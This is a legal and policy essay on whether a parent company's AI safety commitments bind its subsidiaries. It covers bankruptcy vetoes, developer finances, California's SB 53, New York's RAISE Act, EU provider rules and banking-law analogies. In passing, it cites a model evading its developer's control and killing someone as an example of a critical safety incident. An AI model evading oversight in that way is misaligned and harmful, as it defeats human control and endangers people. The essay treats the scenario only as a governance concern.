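In *Intervention Energy Holdings* (2016), a Delaware bankruptcy judge refused to enforce a lender's veto over an oil company's bankruptcy filing. The lender held a single share, whose only real purpose was to prevent a filing. In *Franchise Services of North America* (2018), a federal appeals court upheld the veto of a shareholder that had invested $15 million in preferred stock, even though the shareholder's parent also claimed to be a creditor. In *Pace Industries* (2020), a bankruptcy judge refused to enforce a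 shareholder veto and let the company file, even though the shareholders weren't creditors.

A mission trust's share would fit neither pattern well. The trustees would not be lenders protecting a loan, which should help them, but they would have no money invested, so they would look less like the genuine investor in *Franchise Services*. None of the Foundation vetoes listed in OpenAI's agreement with California mentions a bankruptcy filing.

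Independent directors can block a bankruptcy filing more reliably if they owe ordinary duties to the company. In 2016 an Illinois bankruptcy judge refused to let a lender block a filing through a director who was free to ignore the company's interests. But directors who must consider those interests can still decide to file. When the shopping-mall owner General Growth Properties went bankrupt in 2009, many of its property subsidiaries filed too, although lenders had insisted on independent managers partly to keep the subsidiaries out of a group bankruptcy. The group had replaced some of those managers shortly before the filings. The judge let the cases continue and held that the managers could consider the interests of the whole group.

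The chip vehicle that Valor set up is better insulated than those subsidiaries, because SpaceX doesn't own it and couldn't replace its managers.

Blocking a filing could also backfire. Without one, no automatic stay would prevent a cloud provider from cutting off an insolvent developer under its contract. Three creditors with undisputed, unsecured claims totalling about $21,000 can also usually ask a court to put a company into bankruptcy. They could do this to OpenAI Group PBC, but not to a nonprofit like the OpenAI Foundation.

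### How close the leading developers are to insolvency

None of the four developers looks likely to go bankrupt soon. Anthropic has the clearest accounts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026. In November, Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from its stock-market listing and $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares, according to *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (overfeed.news, 2026).

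Anthropic has about $895.4 billion of commitments, mostly for compute. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that about $213.8 billion of this is conditional or can be cancelled, and that Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion in the year starting October 2026. The $117.6 billion of new money would cover payments at that rate for about 20 months even if every customer left.

The new money would also pay for a safety pause. If Anthropic withdrew products that brought in half its revenue for six months, it would lose about $17 billion in revenue at the third quarter's rate, or roughly 14% of the new money. For now, the trust's directors could hardly argue that a six-month pause would bankrupt the company.

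The later years are less certain. Anthropic's commitments that aren't conditional or cancellable equal about ten years of revenue at the current rate, so the company needs to keep growing. Many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

OpenAI is losing far more money. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) projects that it will use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) puts OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss at more than $10.9 billion, while Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026) puts it at $13.5 billion.

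OpenAI doesn't regularly publish its cash balance. But the $122 billion it raised in March 2026 is more than the $85 billion it expects to use up in those two years, provided that investors hand over all of it. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company had no debt in June, so it had no lenders then who could seize the weights.

OpenAI's compute plans are the main danger to its finances. A July investor presentation put them at $856 billion, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) gives a lower figure, $750 billion in commitments through 2030, and adds that OpenAI has cut its latest fundraising target to $20 billion. A company in that position can survive for years with investors' confidence but could run short of cash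 fairly quickly without it.

The other two developers have profitable businesses or strong credit behind them. SpaceX had revenue of $14.58 billion in the third quarter, and all three major rating agencies consider it a relatively safe borrower. It had $38.4 billion of debt in June, before it signed the new chip lease. Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent, has an even higher credit rating of AA+, so its bankruptcy is very unlikely.

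Defaults seem more likely among the smaller companies that supply compute. Musk wrote in October that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" money for companies that rely solely on AI data centres. He has an interest in saying so, since SpaceX competes with these companies for customers, but Anthropic also warns investors that some of its suppliers may fail to get financing. For instance, $34.9 billion of its commitment to the cloud company Lambda will lapse if Lambda cannot secure a lease on the building.

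## Do AI safety laws bind the parent, the subsidiary or both?

California and New York put most of their AI safety duties on the company that trained the model. A parent's revenue can help bring that company under the stricter rules, but this doesn't make the parent responsible for following them. The European Union instead regulates the company that puts a model on the market, and may be able to base a fine on the whole group's revenue.

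Suppose Larkmoor has reorganized. Larkmoor Models still trains the model, but a new sister company, Larkmoor Access, sells it to the public. Larkmoor Holdings owns both and publishes the safety policy, which forbids any release without the safety board's approval.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) contains three definitions that matter for corporate groups:

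- A **frontier developer** is "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model".
- A **large frontier developer** is one that "together with its affiliates collectively had annual gross revenues in excess of" $500 million in the previous calendar year.
- An **affiliate** is "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person", even if other companies stand between them.

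Models is a frontier developer because it trained the model. Suppose it earned $20 million last year, all in fees from Access, and Access earned $490 million from customers. Adding the two revenues gives $510 million, which would make Models a large frontier developer. Group accounts would show $490 million, which would not, because they would count the customers' money that Access used to pay the fees only once. The Act doesn't specify which method to use.

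Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that affiliates could include major investors. But an investor would need control to qualify, and Microsoft's roughly 27% stake in OpenAI's business probably doesn't give it control.

Counting Access's revenue doesn't give Access any duties. Apart from its own definition, the word "affiliate" appears in the Act only in the revenue test. Legislators evidently knew how to include affiliates but left them out of the duties.

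A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its own framework, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation. The penalty gives a published safety policy legal force it would otherwise lack, but it is small for the largest companies, such as Anthropic, which took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

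The developer pays the penalty. If Models had no money, California would join its unpaid creditors and would need a separate legal basis to collect from Holdings. California would probably have a weak argument that Holdings "initiated" the training by approving the budget. The definition also requires a developer to have used the computing power or to intend to use it, and legislators probably added "initiated" to cover models whose training isn't finished. *Bestfoods* also protects ordinary supervision by a parent, such as approving a subsidiary's budget. California would have a better case if Holdings' own staff had run the training.

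### Training, selling and owning a model

SB 53 is harder to apply when one subsidiary develops a model and another deploys it. A developer must publish a report on a new model's risks by the time it deploys the model, and deploying a model means making it available to "a third party". If Access counts as a third party, Models must publish the report by the time it gives Access the model. If Access doesn't count, Models never deploys anything, and nobody has to publish the report, because Access deploys the model but isn't a developer.

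A court would probably choose the first reading, because Access is a separate company and the Act calls for a liberal interpretation that serves its purposes. But handing a model over mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so Models could claim that it gave Access the model for further testing.

Affiliates can also divide training between them. Suppose Models uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training and Access uses another 3 × 10²⁵ to refine the result, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. Later refinement counts towards the threshold, so this appears to be a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing power "the person" used, and neither company used 10²⁶ operations. On a literal reading, the model has no frontier developer. A judge would probably resist that result, but the Act doesn't combine affiliates' computing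 power, although it does combine their revenue.

The duties also don't depend on who owns the weights. If Models transferred its weights to Holdings, Models would still be the developer, and Holdings wouldn't become one merely by owning them. Nor would someone who bought the weights in a bankruptcy sale. Most of the likely buyers already train frontier models and so need a framework anyway, but a cloud company that had never trained one might not.

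The Act's whistleblower protection is also weaker across company boundaries. It covers employees responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model evading its developer's control and killing someone. They can report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate. To be protected, an engineer at Models who warned Holdings' safety board would have to argue that the board had authority over Models' staff.

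A large developer must also let these employees report dangers anonymously, and share the reports with its own officers and directors at least quarterly. That would help directors like Blue Bell's, who apparently never heard about the listeria. But at Larkmoor the reports would go to the directors of Models, and the Act wouldn't require anyone to pass them on to the safety board.

### New York's RAISE Act

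New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment adopted California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

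The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines developers and affiliates as California does. Unlike SB 53, it also defines "person", and the definition includes a joint venture and any "group of persons acting in concert". New York could argue that Holdings, Models and Access acted together and are therefore one developer. All three might then be liable for a penalty.

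This reading seems too broad, because there would be no need to add affiliates' revenue separately if every corporate group were already a single person. A narrower reading would cover only companies that train a model together. In the example of divided training, it would make Models and Access one developer and would include Holdings only if it took part in the training.

New York also requires large developers to file a statement identifying themselves and their main owners. If neither the developer nor its ultimate parent has listed shares, the statement must name everyone who owns at least 5% of the developer. If the parent is listed, the statement need only name owners of 50% or more. The developer must update the statement every two years and whenever ownership of the model changes. A transfer of weights between sister companies would therefore require a new filing.

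The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. It applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a model without the required statement, so it might reach Access, although only large developers have to file.

EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened and that developers must register by the day the law takes effect. The state must publish a list of those that have registered, so in early 2027 the public may learn which company in each corporate group accepts that it is the developer.

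### OpenAI's two frameworks

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal obligations in California and the EU. The framework appears under the name "OpenAI" alone, but it names OpenAI OpCo, LLC as responsible for complying with California's SB 53 and OpenAI Ireland Limited as responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. It doesn't mention OpenAI Group PBC, whose directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety issues.

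This is useful evidence that OpCo trains the models, since SB 53 puts the duty on whoever trained them. But OpenAI cannot choose who owes that duty by publishing a document, so the PBC would owe it too if it also trained the models.

OpenAI presents material changes to the new framework to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee "for oversight". The framework doesn't require the committee's approval, though the Foundation's unpublished contract with the PBC might.

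The older Preparedness Framework remains in use. OpenAI (2026) calls it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. Not For Private Gain calls the new document a "watered-down version" of it. The two differ in several ways:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a critical level of ability | OpenAI stops further development | No such promise, but OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable |
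| Outside experts | OpenAI will work with them on tests | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered in some cases, for risks from evading oversight |
| Harmful manipulation of people | No longer a tracked category | Covered, though OpenAI calls its approach exploratory |
| Penalty under SB 53 for breaking it | Probably none | Up to $1 million per violation |

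The last row depends on OpenAI's own label, because OpenAI calls the new document the framework that SB 53 requires. The older Preparedness Framework arguably belongs there too, since it fits the Act's definition of a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. In the new document, OpenAI also refers readers to an appendix of the old one for details of how it decides on deployment, and a court might treat that appendix as part of the enforceable text. The rest of the Preparedness Framework would probably stay voluntary, since the Act leaves each developer to write its own framework.

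OpenAI could still be liable for misdescribing what it does under the older framework. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. If OpCo said it had followed the Preparedness Framework when it knew it hadn't, that statement could lead to a penalty even if the breach itself could not.

Keeping two frameworks lets OpenAI make its more ambitious promises where breaking them carries a lower penalty. That may be better than making every safety promise subject to fines, because a company might then make fewer of them. But people who read the Preparedness Framework could easily assume that all of it has legal force.

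California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack doesn't directly test which company AI safety laws bind, because the California Department of Justice brought it under other laws. To collect a penalty under SB 53, the state would probably need to add OpCo as a defendant or show that the PBC had trained the models. OpenAI once opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

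### The EU's "provider"

The EU AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, meaning the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. The provider of Larkmoor's model would normally be Models, because its supply of the model to Access for sale in Europe can count as placing it on the market. Access would be the provider if it had commissioned the model and sold it under its own name.

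The EU has a more definite answer for divided training. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally counts as the provider of the modified version if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. In the earlier example Access used 37.5%, so it would probably be a provider.

OpenAI names its Irish subsidiary as the provider of its most capable models in the EU, and makes that company's directors responsible for overseeing the models' risks there. This gives European regulators a local company to deal with. But if OpCo develops the models, the Irish company meets the definition of a provider only by having OpCo develop them, perhaps under a contract. The Commission could disagree with OpenAI's choice. The Irish directors also have limited independence, since OpCo controls their company through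 another subsidiary and could presumably replace them.

### Could a parent pay the EU fine?

The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover (revenue) or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose the provider is a European subsidiary of Larkmoor with turnover of €400 million, and the whole group has turnover of €20 billion. Three percent of the subsidiary's turnover is €12 million, so the maximum fine would be €15 million. If group turnover counted, the maximum would be €600 million.

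European competition law would use the larger figure. It applies to "undertakings", economic units that can include several companies. In 2004 the Commission fined the Dutch chemicals company Akzo Nobel and four subsidiaries €20.99 million over a cartel in choline chloride, an animal-feed additive. The parent argued that it shouldn't have to answer for its subsidiaries. In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision, using reasoning with three steps:

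1. A parent is liable if it has decisive influence over how a subsidiary behaves in the market.
2. If the parent owns all of the subsidiary, the court presumes that it uses that influence.
3. The parent can escape liability by proving that the subsidiary acted independently, which is difficult.

This is almost the opposite of the American approach in *Bestfoods*, where owning and supervising a subsidiary is not enough.

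It is unclear whether the presumption applies to the AI Act. The Act's general rules on fines use the word "undertaking", and its use of worldwide turnover suggests that fines should be large enough to deter big groups. But the separate rule for general-purpose models refers only to providers and "their" turnover. The preamble to the EU's data-protection law explicitly adopts the competition-law meaning of "undertaking", while the AI Act's preamble has no similar passage.

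The data-protection cases suggest a possible compromise. In rulings from 2023 and 2025, on the property company Deutsche Wohnen and the furniture chain ILVA, the Court of Justice used the concept of an undertaking to set the maximum fine, based on the whole undertaking's turnover, but not to decide who had broken the law. If the court took the same approach to AI, Larkmoor's subsidiary could face a fine of up to €600 million, but Holdings would not automatically have to pay it. Holdings would still have a strong reason to care, because a fine that large might bankrupt the subsidiary.

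If the full presumption applied, it could probably reach from OpenAI Ireland up to OpenAI Global, which owns 99% of OpCo. Higher up, outside investors have larger stakes, so the Commission might have to prove each parent's influence. A 2021 ruling would help the Commission, because the Court of Justice applied the presumption to Goldman Sachs on the grounds that it had held all the votes in a cable maker, though not all the shares. The OpenAI Foundation doesn't hold all the PBC's votes, but it alone appoints the directors, which would be good evidence of influence.

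### A release without approval

Suppose Larkmoor's safety board rejects the model, but Models hands it to Access, which releases it in California, New York and Europe.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duties | Models | Models, perhaps with other companies that helped to train the model | Probably Models; Access if it commissioned or heavily modified the model |
| Whether affiliates' revenue counts | Yes, towards the size threshold | Yes, towards the size threshold | Perhaps, towards the maximum fine |
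| Who pays a penalty | Models | Models, perhaps with those companies | The provider; the parent's liability is unsettled |
| Whether Holdings' policy is enforceable | Only if Models adopts it | Probably only if Models adopts it | Not by itself |

The two American laws are clearest when one company trains and sells the model. Here, if Models never adopted Holdings' policy and has no framework of its own, California could penalize Models for lacking a framework, but not for ignoring the safety board.

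If Models adopted the policy as its framework, the release looks like a violation. Models might reply that the policy restricts releases to the public and that Access made the release. A better-written framework would also prohibit Models from transferring the weights to a sister company without the board's approval.

Models could also remove the approval requirement from its framework the day before it gives Access the model. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons, so Models could announce the change weeks later. Until then, it would have to avoid misleading anyone about its framework.

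Even a clear violation might not stop the release. SB 53 sets a civil penalty for breaking a framework but doesn't expressly provide a power to block a model. To block one, California would have to ask a court for an order under another law, such as the unfair competition law it is using against OpenAI.

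## What would make a parent's safety commitment bind its subsidiaries?

A lender that doesn't want to rank behind a subsidiary's creditors can ask the subsidiary for a guarantee, lend to it directly, restrict its conduct through promises called covenants, or take security over its property. Each has a safety version that either gives the subsidiary its own duty or moves power closer to the subsidiary's engineers.

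| Creditor's device | Safety version | Who could enforce it | If someone buys the company | In bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee from the subsidiary | The subsidiary signs the commitment | The other parties to the contract | Still binds the subsidiary, but not someone who buys only the weights | The subsidiary can reject it and owe damages |
| Direct loan to the subsidiary | A safety body on the subsidiary's board | Its members, by voting | The new owner can usually replace them | They usually stay in Chapter 11 but lose control in Chapter 7 |
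| Covenant | A ban on moving the weights without consent | Whoever holds the right to consent | Still binds the company, and can require consent to the purchase | A judge may approve a sale anyway |
| Security interest | A special share in the subsidiary, or outside custody of the weights | The shareholder or custodian | Both can survive if the documents provide for it | A judge can approve a sale without a shareholder vote, and the custodian may have to return the weights |

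### The subsidiary's own signature

Larkmoor Models could sign a contract not to release a model without the safety board's approval. It would then be bound directly, just as it would be if it guaranteed a loan.

Companies under common control can amend an agreement among themselves at will unless an outsider has rights under it, as the bankruptcy lawyer Thomas Moers Mayer points out in *Dangerous Defects in Resolution Planning for Global Systemically Important Banks*. If Models made its promise only to Larkmoor Holdings, the two could cancel it the night before a launch. An independent trust or a government laboratory should therefore be able to enforce the contract and refuse amendments.

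If someone bought all the shares in Models, the contract would still bind the company. To cover a sale of the weights alone, the contract would have to forbid Models from selling them to anyone who hadn't signed it. A bankruptcy judge might still approve a sale to a buyer who hadn't signed.

The main drawback is lost flexibility, which could deter investors. The best objection is that the outsider enforcing the contract will have interests of its own. A cloud provider could enforce it effectively by cutting off access to chips, but several cloud providers also sell competing models and would gain from a rival's delay. A trust with no business in AI would be safer, though it would need money for technical staff and lawyers.

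### A safety body on the subsidiary's board

A creditor who lends directly to Models can collect from it without waiting for Holdings. The safety board could likewise gain direct authority over Models by becoming a committee of Models' directors, with a charter clause that forbids any release without the committee's vote. It could then demand test results from Models' staff and give orders to Models' executives without going through another company.

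The members would take on the legal duties of directors, and Models would have to pay and insure them. If Models became insolvent, the members would also have to consider its creditors' interests.

The strongest objection is that Holdings could dismiss the committee's members, much as Google could abolish DeepMind's internal councils. An outside body could hold the sole power to appoint and remove them, as Anthropic's trust does for four of seven directors. But Holdings would then give up some control and might be unable to overrule a committee that was too lax. Larkmoor Compute and Larkmoor Access would need committees of their own, or at least a duty to obey this one.

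### A ban on moving the weights

Lenders use covenants to stop a borrower from giving away the property they expect to be repaid from. Models could similarly promise not to copy, license or transfer its weights outside a list of approved servers without the safety board's written consent. The promise should expressly cover sister companies, or Models could hand the weights to Access.

If the covenant is part of a large loan, the lender can usually demand the whole balance at once after a serious breach. For a big developer, that would be far more than the maximum penalty under SB 53.

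Developers copy weights constantly to serve customers, so requiring permission for each copy would be unworkable. A list of approved servers would cover routine copying. The lender's incentives are a harder problem, because a lender mainly wants its money back. It may waive a breach for a fee, and it might even welcome the release of a profitable model. The safety board or a trust should therefore hold the right to consent, with the lender's right to repayment as an extra penalty.

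### A special share or custody of the weights

For safety, the closest equivalent to a lender's security is a veto or physical control over the weights.

A trust could hold a special share in Models with a veto over releasing or selling the weights. This veto would go further than the OpenAI Foundation's vetoes. The trust would keep it even if Holdings sold all its shares in Models. The trust would also need a veto over mergers, since a merger can cancel a class of shares. The veto over the weights would make Models harder to sell. It would be much less useful in bankruptcy, and judges have refused to enforce some special shares designed to block a filing.

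Custody is the only one of these devices that can work without a vote or a court order. An outside firm could hold part of the key that decrypts the weights, so Models could not load them onto new machines without the firm's help. If the safety board objected to a launch, the firm would withhold its part of the key.

The FDIC has done something similar with money. In 2020 it approved deposit insurance for a bank owned by the payments company Square. Mayer reports that Square had to place $50 million in its bank's name at an unaffiliated bank. He contrasts this with the largest banking groups, where the assets pledged to support a bank often seem to be deposits at that same bank, with no disclosed limit on withdrawals.

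Custody of weights would fail in much the same way if Models kept a usable copy, and it almost has to keep one. Servers must decrypt a model to run it, and researchers need access to train it. A custodian could probably prevent an official launch on new servers but couldn't stop a determined insider from copying the weights. Custody would also give thieves another target and might delay an urgent fix. If Models went bankrupt, the custodian would generally have to hand over property that belonged to Models.

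### The source-of-strength duty

Bank regulators have spent decades on the related problem of how to make a parent support its subsidiary. Since 1984 a Federal Reserve rule has required a bank's parent to serve as "a source of financial and managerial strength" for the bank.

Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown, argues in *Samson's Toupée* that this duty has little force unless the parent has also signed a contract. After the mortgage lender IndyMac failed in 2008, the FDIC claimed more than $5 billion from its parent, mainly for failing to maintain the bank's capital. It collected about $5.6 million, about a tenth of a cent on the dollar. The FDIC also mentioned a duty to maintain capital in its claim against Washington Mutual's parent, but only in three of 57 paragraphs, and nobody litigated the point.

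Congress wrote the duty into law in 2010, but it defined strength as the "ability" to provide financial assistance, which isn't clearly an obligation to provide it. Regulators were supposed to issue detailed rules within about a year, but Levitin found that they still hadn't in 2024.

The duty has worked better when the parent and its banks were still in business. In 1988 the Fed ordered MCorp, a Texas banking group, to support its failing banks. MCorp went bankrupt and fought the order to the Supreme Court, which let the Fed's proceedings continue without deciding whether the duty was valid. The Fed dropped its order only after MCorp put more capital into its remaining banks. Regulators also pressed the parent of the Bank of New England to put about $500 million into its bank. After the bank failed anyway, the parent's bankruptcy trustee sued and recovered $140 million.

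So even a vague duty can influence a parent that needs its regulator's goodwill. It is much less reliable once the bank has failed and the parent's own creditors want the money.

### Section 365(o)

Parent companies used to promise regulators that they would maintain a bank's capital, then go bankrupt and reject the promise. Congress responded in 1990 with section 365(o) of the Bankruptcy Code. A parent in Chapter 11 must now keep such a promise and immediately make up any shortfall. If it moves to a Chapter 7 liquidation, the regulator's claim ranks ahead of the parent's bondholders, but behind taxes and the costs of the bankruptcy.

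Courts have enforced these commitments even when they were fairly informal. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld one that the parent had called a "stipulation" and said was not a contract. But regulators have also lost because of how they worded the documents:

- In the case of Colonial BancGroup, the parent had made its promise to the Federal Reserve, and the court held that it should have made it to the FDIC, the bank's own regulator. The court also thought a promise to "assist" the bank was too vague, and that nobody could make up the shortfall of a bank that had already closed.
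- In the case of AmTrust, the regulator's order told the parent's directors to raise the bank's capital and did not address the parent itself.

The phrase "PBC actions" in OpenAI's agreement with California could cause similar trouble if OpCo released a model.

The FDIC seems to have learned from these defeats. Since 2021 it has required the parent of any new industrial bank, a type that commercial companies can own, to sign an agreement with both the FDIC and the bank. The bank's signature matters because if the bank fails, the FDIC takes over its rights and can enforce the agreement against the parent.

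### Silicon Valley Bank's parent

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023. Its parent, SVB Financial Group, had about $2.1 billion on deposit there. The parent withdrew roughly $150 million before the FDIC blocked the rest on 16 March, and filed for bankruptcy the next day.

Levitin treats this as the clearest recent example of the duty's weakness. The parent had apparently never signed a commitment to maintain the bank's capital. The FDIC filed no claim in the parent's bankruptcy, and when the parent sued for its deposit, the FDIC did not mention the source-of-strength duty. Mayer adds that on the day the bank failed, the Fed offered a draft agreement that was non-binding and addressed only the parent's directors. An investor in the parent's debt hired Levitin as a consultant after he previewed his argument in a blog post, but his account of the FDIC's earlier losses doesn't depend on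 this case.

The parent lost anyway when Judge Beth Labson Freeman held on 28 August 2026, after a three-week trial, that the FDIC could keep all of the $1.71 billion the parent was still claiming. According to *FDIC won't have to return $1.71 billion to SVB creditors* (Williams, 2026), the judge found that management had negligently put yield ahead of safety.

Legge explains in *Court Finds FDIC-R Entitled to Fully Offset SVB Financial Trust’s $1.71B Deposit* that the judge held the parent liable for helping its officers breach their duties to the bank, and separately because the officers had acted as the parent's agents. The officers had bought long-term securities for the bank while repeatedly exceeding its limits on interest-rate risk, which caused losses of at least $4.52 billion. They also had the bank pay its parent a $294 million dividend while the bank was in serious trouble.

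The parent relied on the *Bestfoods* presumption that shared officers act for the subsidiary. The judge refused to apply it because the bank had no policies, committees or officers independent of its parent. She wrote that the parent had chosen to run the bank this way and "must live with the consequences".

SVB's parent therefore lost the kind of deposit that Washington Mutual's parent had kept, although the ruling could still change on appeal.

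The decision weakens Levitin's claim that a parent without a contract escapes its bank's losses, but it supports his view of the source-of-strength duty, which played no part in the outcome. The FDIC had to prove specific misconduct, more than three years after the bank failed, and could collect only because it already held the parent's money. A federal appeals court has since ruled that the FDIC did not need to file a bankruptcy claim to keep its setoff defence, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Says FDIC Need Not File Claim To Save SVB Setoff*. But setoff could only cancel what the FDIC owed the parent, and the bank's losses were more than twice that amount.

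The ruling makes it riskier for AI developers to supervise a subsidiary through shared executives. If Holdings' executives ran Models under group-wide policies, and Models had no committees or officers of its own, a court could attribute those executives' mistakes to Holdings.

### Levitin's guarantee and the replies

Levitin wants regulators or Congress to make every bank's parent guarantee all the bank's debts. The bank's creditors could then claim against the parent's other assets alongside the parent's bondholders. He expects those bondholders to charge more interest when a bank takes more risk, which would discourage the risk and warn regulators about it. The parent's shareholders would keep their limited liability.

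Mayer calls the proposal unworkable. Thousands of depositors and other creditors could sue the parent, but only after the bank had failed, and their claims would be hard to reconcile with the order in which a failed bank must pay its creditors. He also doubts that regulators could impose such a guarantee without a new statute. He would rather they demand properly written section 365(o) commitments, which can require a parent to act while the bank is still open. Levitin replies that regulators have repeatedly botched these contracts, so public policy should not depend on regulators drafting them well.

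Mayer's approach looks better for preventing a failure, since it gives a regulator something to enforce beforehand. Levitin's has an advantage in AI that neither of them discusses. In the earlier example of close supervision, Holdings did better by staying away when Models was worth only $100 million. If Holdings had guaranteed Models' liabilities, it would bear the full $1 billion of harm either way:

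**Without supervision: 2% × $1 billion = $20 million**

**With supervision: 1% × $1 billion = $10 million**

Supervision would then save Holdings $10 million, however little Models was worth. This still assumes Holdings can pay. A guarantee gives a company no extra reason to avoid harm beyond what the whole group could pay for, and some AI disasters could cause more harm than that.

Bondholders might also misjudge the risk. IFLR's *Holdco/opco interpretation drives sub debt confusion* reports that lawyers doubted some asset managers understood the difference between a bank's debt and its parent's. Others in the article thought investors understood it well enough and were just desperate for higher returns. Either way, the price of a parent's bonds may be a poor warning of a dangerous model.

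### Loss-absorbing debt and resolution plans

Regulators deliberately use structural subordination in the eight largest American banking groups. A 2017 rule requires each parent to issue long-term debt worth at least 6% of the group's risk-weighted assets. If the group suffers huge losses, regulators plan for only the parent to go bankrupt and for its bondholders to bear the losses, while the bank stays open and pays its own creditors.

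Mayer objects that writing off the parent's bonds doesn't help the bank unless money or debt relief reaches it. The groups have support agreements for this purpose, but regulators apparently can't veto amendments to them. The banks' lobby group defended such agreements by offering to show that directors would decide that performing them was in their companies' interest. Mayer replies that a promise isn't binding if it depends on the directors' judgement at the time.

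The largest groups must also write resolution plans, which describe how they would go through bankruptcy without bringing down the financial system. Regulators can impose stricter requirements on a group whose plan is inadequate. But the plans don't bind the bankruptcy court, and some depend on the parent filing an emergency request that nobody could force it to file.

Loss-absorbing debt has no good safety equivalent, because writing off Holdings' bonds would not retrieve a released model. Resolution plans are more promising. An AI developer could be required to state which company holds the weights, which companies control the chips, and who would pay the security staff if the money ran out. Even a short public version of such a plan would answer questions about OpenAI that its court filings leave open.

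### Which parts could work for AI

A bank supervisor can calculate a capital shortfall in dollars, order the parent to fill it, and close the bank if the parent doesn't. No American agency has comparable powers over an AI developer, and a shortfall in safety has no accepted unit of measurement. If a promise to "assist" a bank was too vague for a court, a promise to keep a model "safe" would probably be even harder to enforce.

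A measurable standard is not enough either. Mayer cites the Fed's account that Silicon Valley Bank had adequate capital until the day it closed. A developer could likewise pass every agreed test just before its model did something the tests hadn't covered.

The timing is also less favourable. A parent can add to a bank's capital at any point before the bank fails, but once weights are public, Models would be in the same position as Colonial's parent, with nothing left to fix.

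But some safety promises are specific enough to enforce. An inspector could check whether the weights were stored only on listed servers, whether security staff were at work, and whether the safety board had approved a launch in writing. Congress could pass a version of section 365(o) for promises like these, so that a bankrupt developer had to keep guarding its weights and a buyer had to take over the duty. Congress would first have to choose an agency to receive the promises.

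Lenders would charge more if the cost of guarding the weights came ahead of their claims. Congress addressed a similar worry in 1991 by capping a parent's guarantee of an undercapitalized bank's recovery plan at 5% of the bank's assets. Mayer explains that unlimited commitments had scared off buyers for troubled savings banks. A limit on the guarding budget could serve the same purpose, though the budget would have to last long enough to find a buyer or destroy the weights.

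### The halted release with every subsidiary's signature

Suppose all four Larkmoor companies sign a contract with an independent trust. The contract forbids them to release a model, or move its weights off listed servers, without the safety board's written approval. Compute must cut off any model released without approval, and nobody can amend the contract without the trust's agreement. On Monday, as before, the board votes to stop Wednesday's release.

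| What happens next | Under Holdings' policy alone | With every company's signature |
|---|---|---|
| Models' directors want to launch anyway | Holdings must order them to stop or replace them | A launch would breach Models' own contract, and the trust can ask a court to stop it |
| Models gives the weights to Access | Perhaps nobody has broken a rule | Both companies are in breach |
| Access launches the model | Holdings must persuade Compute's directors to cut off the chips | Compute already has a duty to cut them off |
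| Holdings sides with Models | It can withdraw the policy | It needs the trust's consent |

On paper, the contract almost completely closes the gap between the companies. It also gives Models' engineers a clear reason to refuse an order to launch, because obeying would put their own employer in breach.

The trust would still have to act by Wednesday. Courts can issue emergency orders within a day or two, but the trust could get one in time only if somebody told it on Monday or Tuesday and could explain the danger to a judge. If Access published the weights instead of running the model on Compute's chips, cutting off the chips would achieve little.

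The contract also doesn't bind companies outside the group that haven't signed it, including Compute's cloud provider and any licensee with its own copy of the model. In bankruptcy, Models might be able to reject the contract and sell the weights to a buyer who isn't bound by it.

The safety board also has to find out about the danger, so the contract should require Models to send it test results directly and let employees report to it without going through their managers. The contract should also cover internal tests like the ones that led to the Hugging Face attack.
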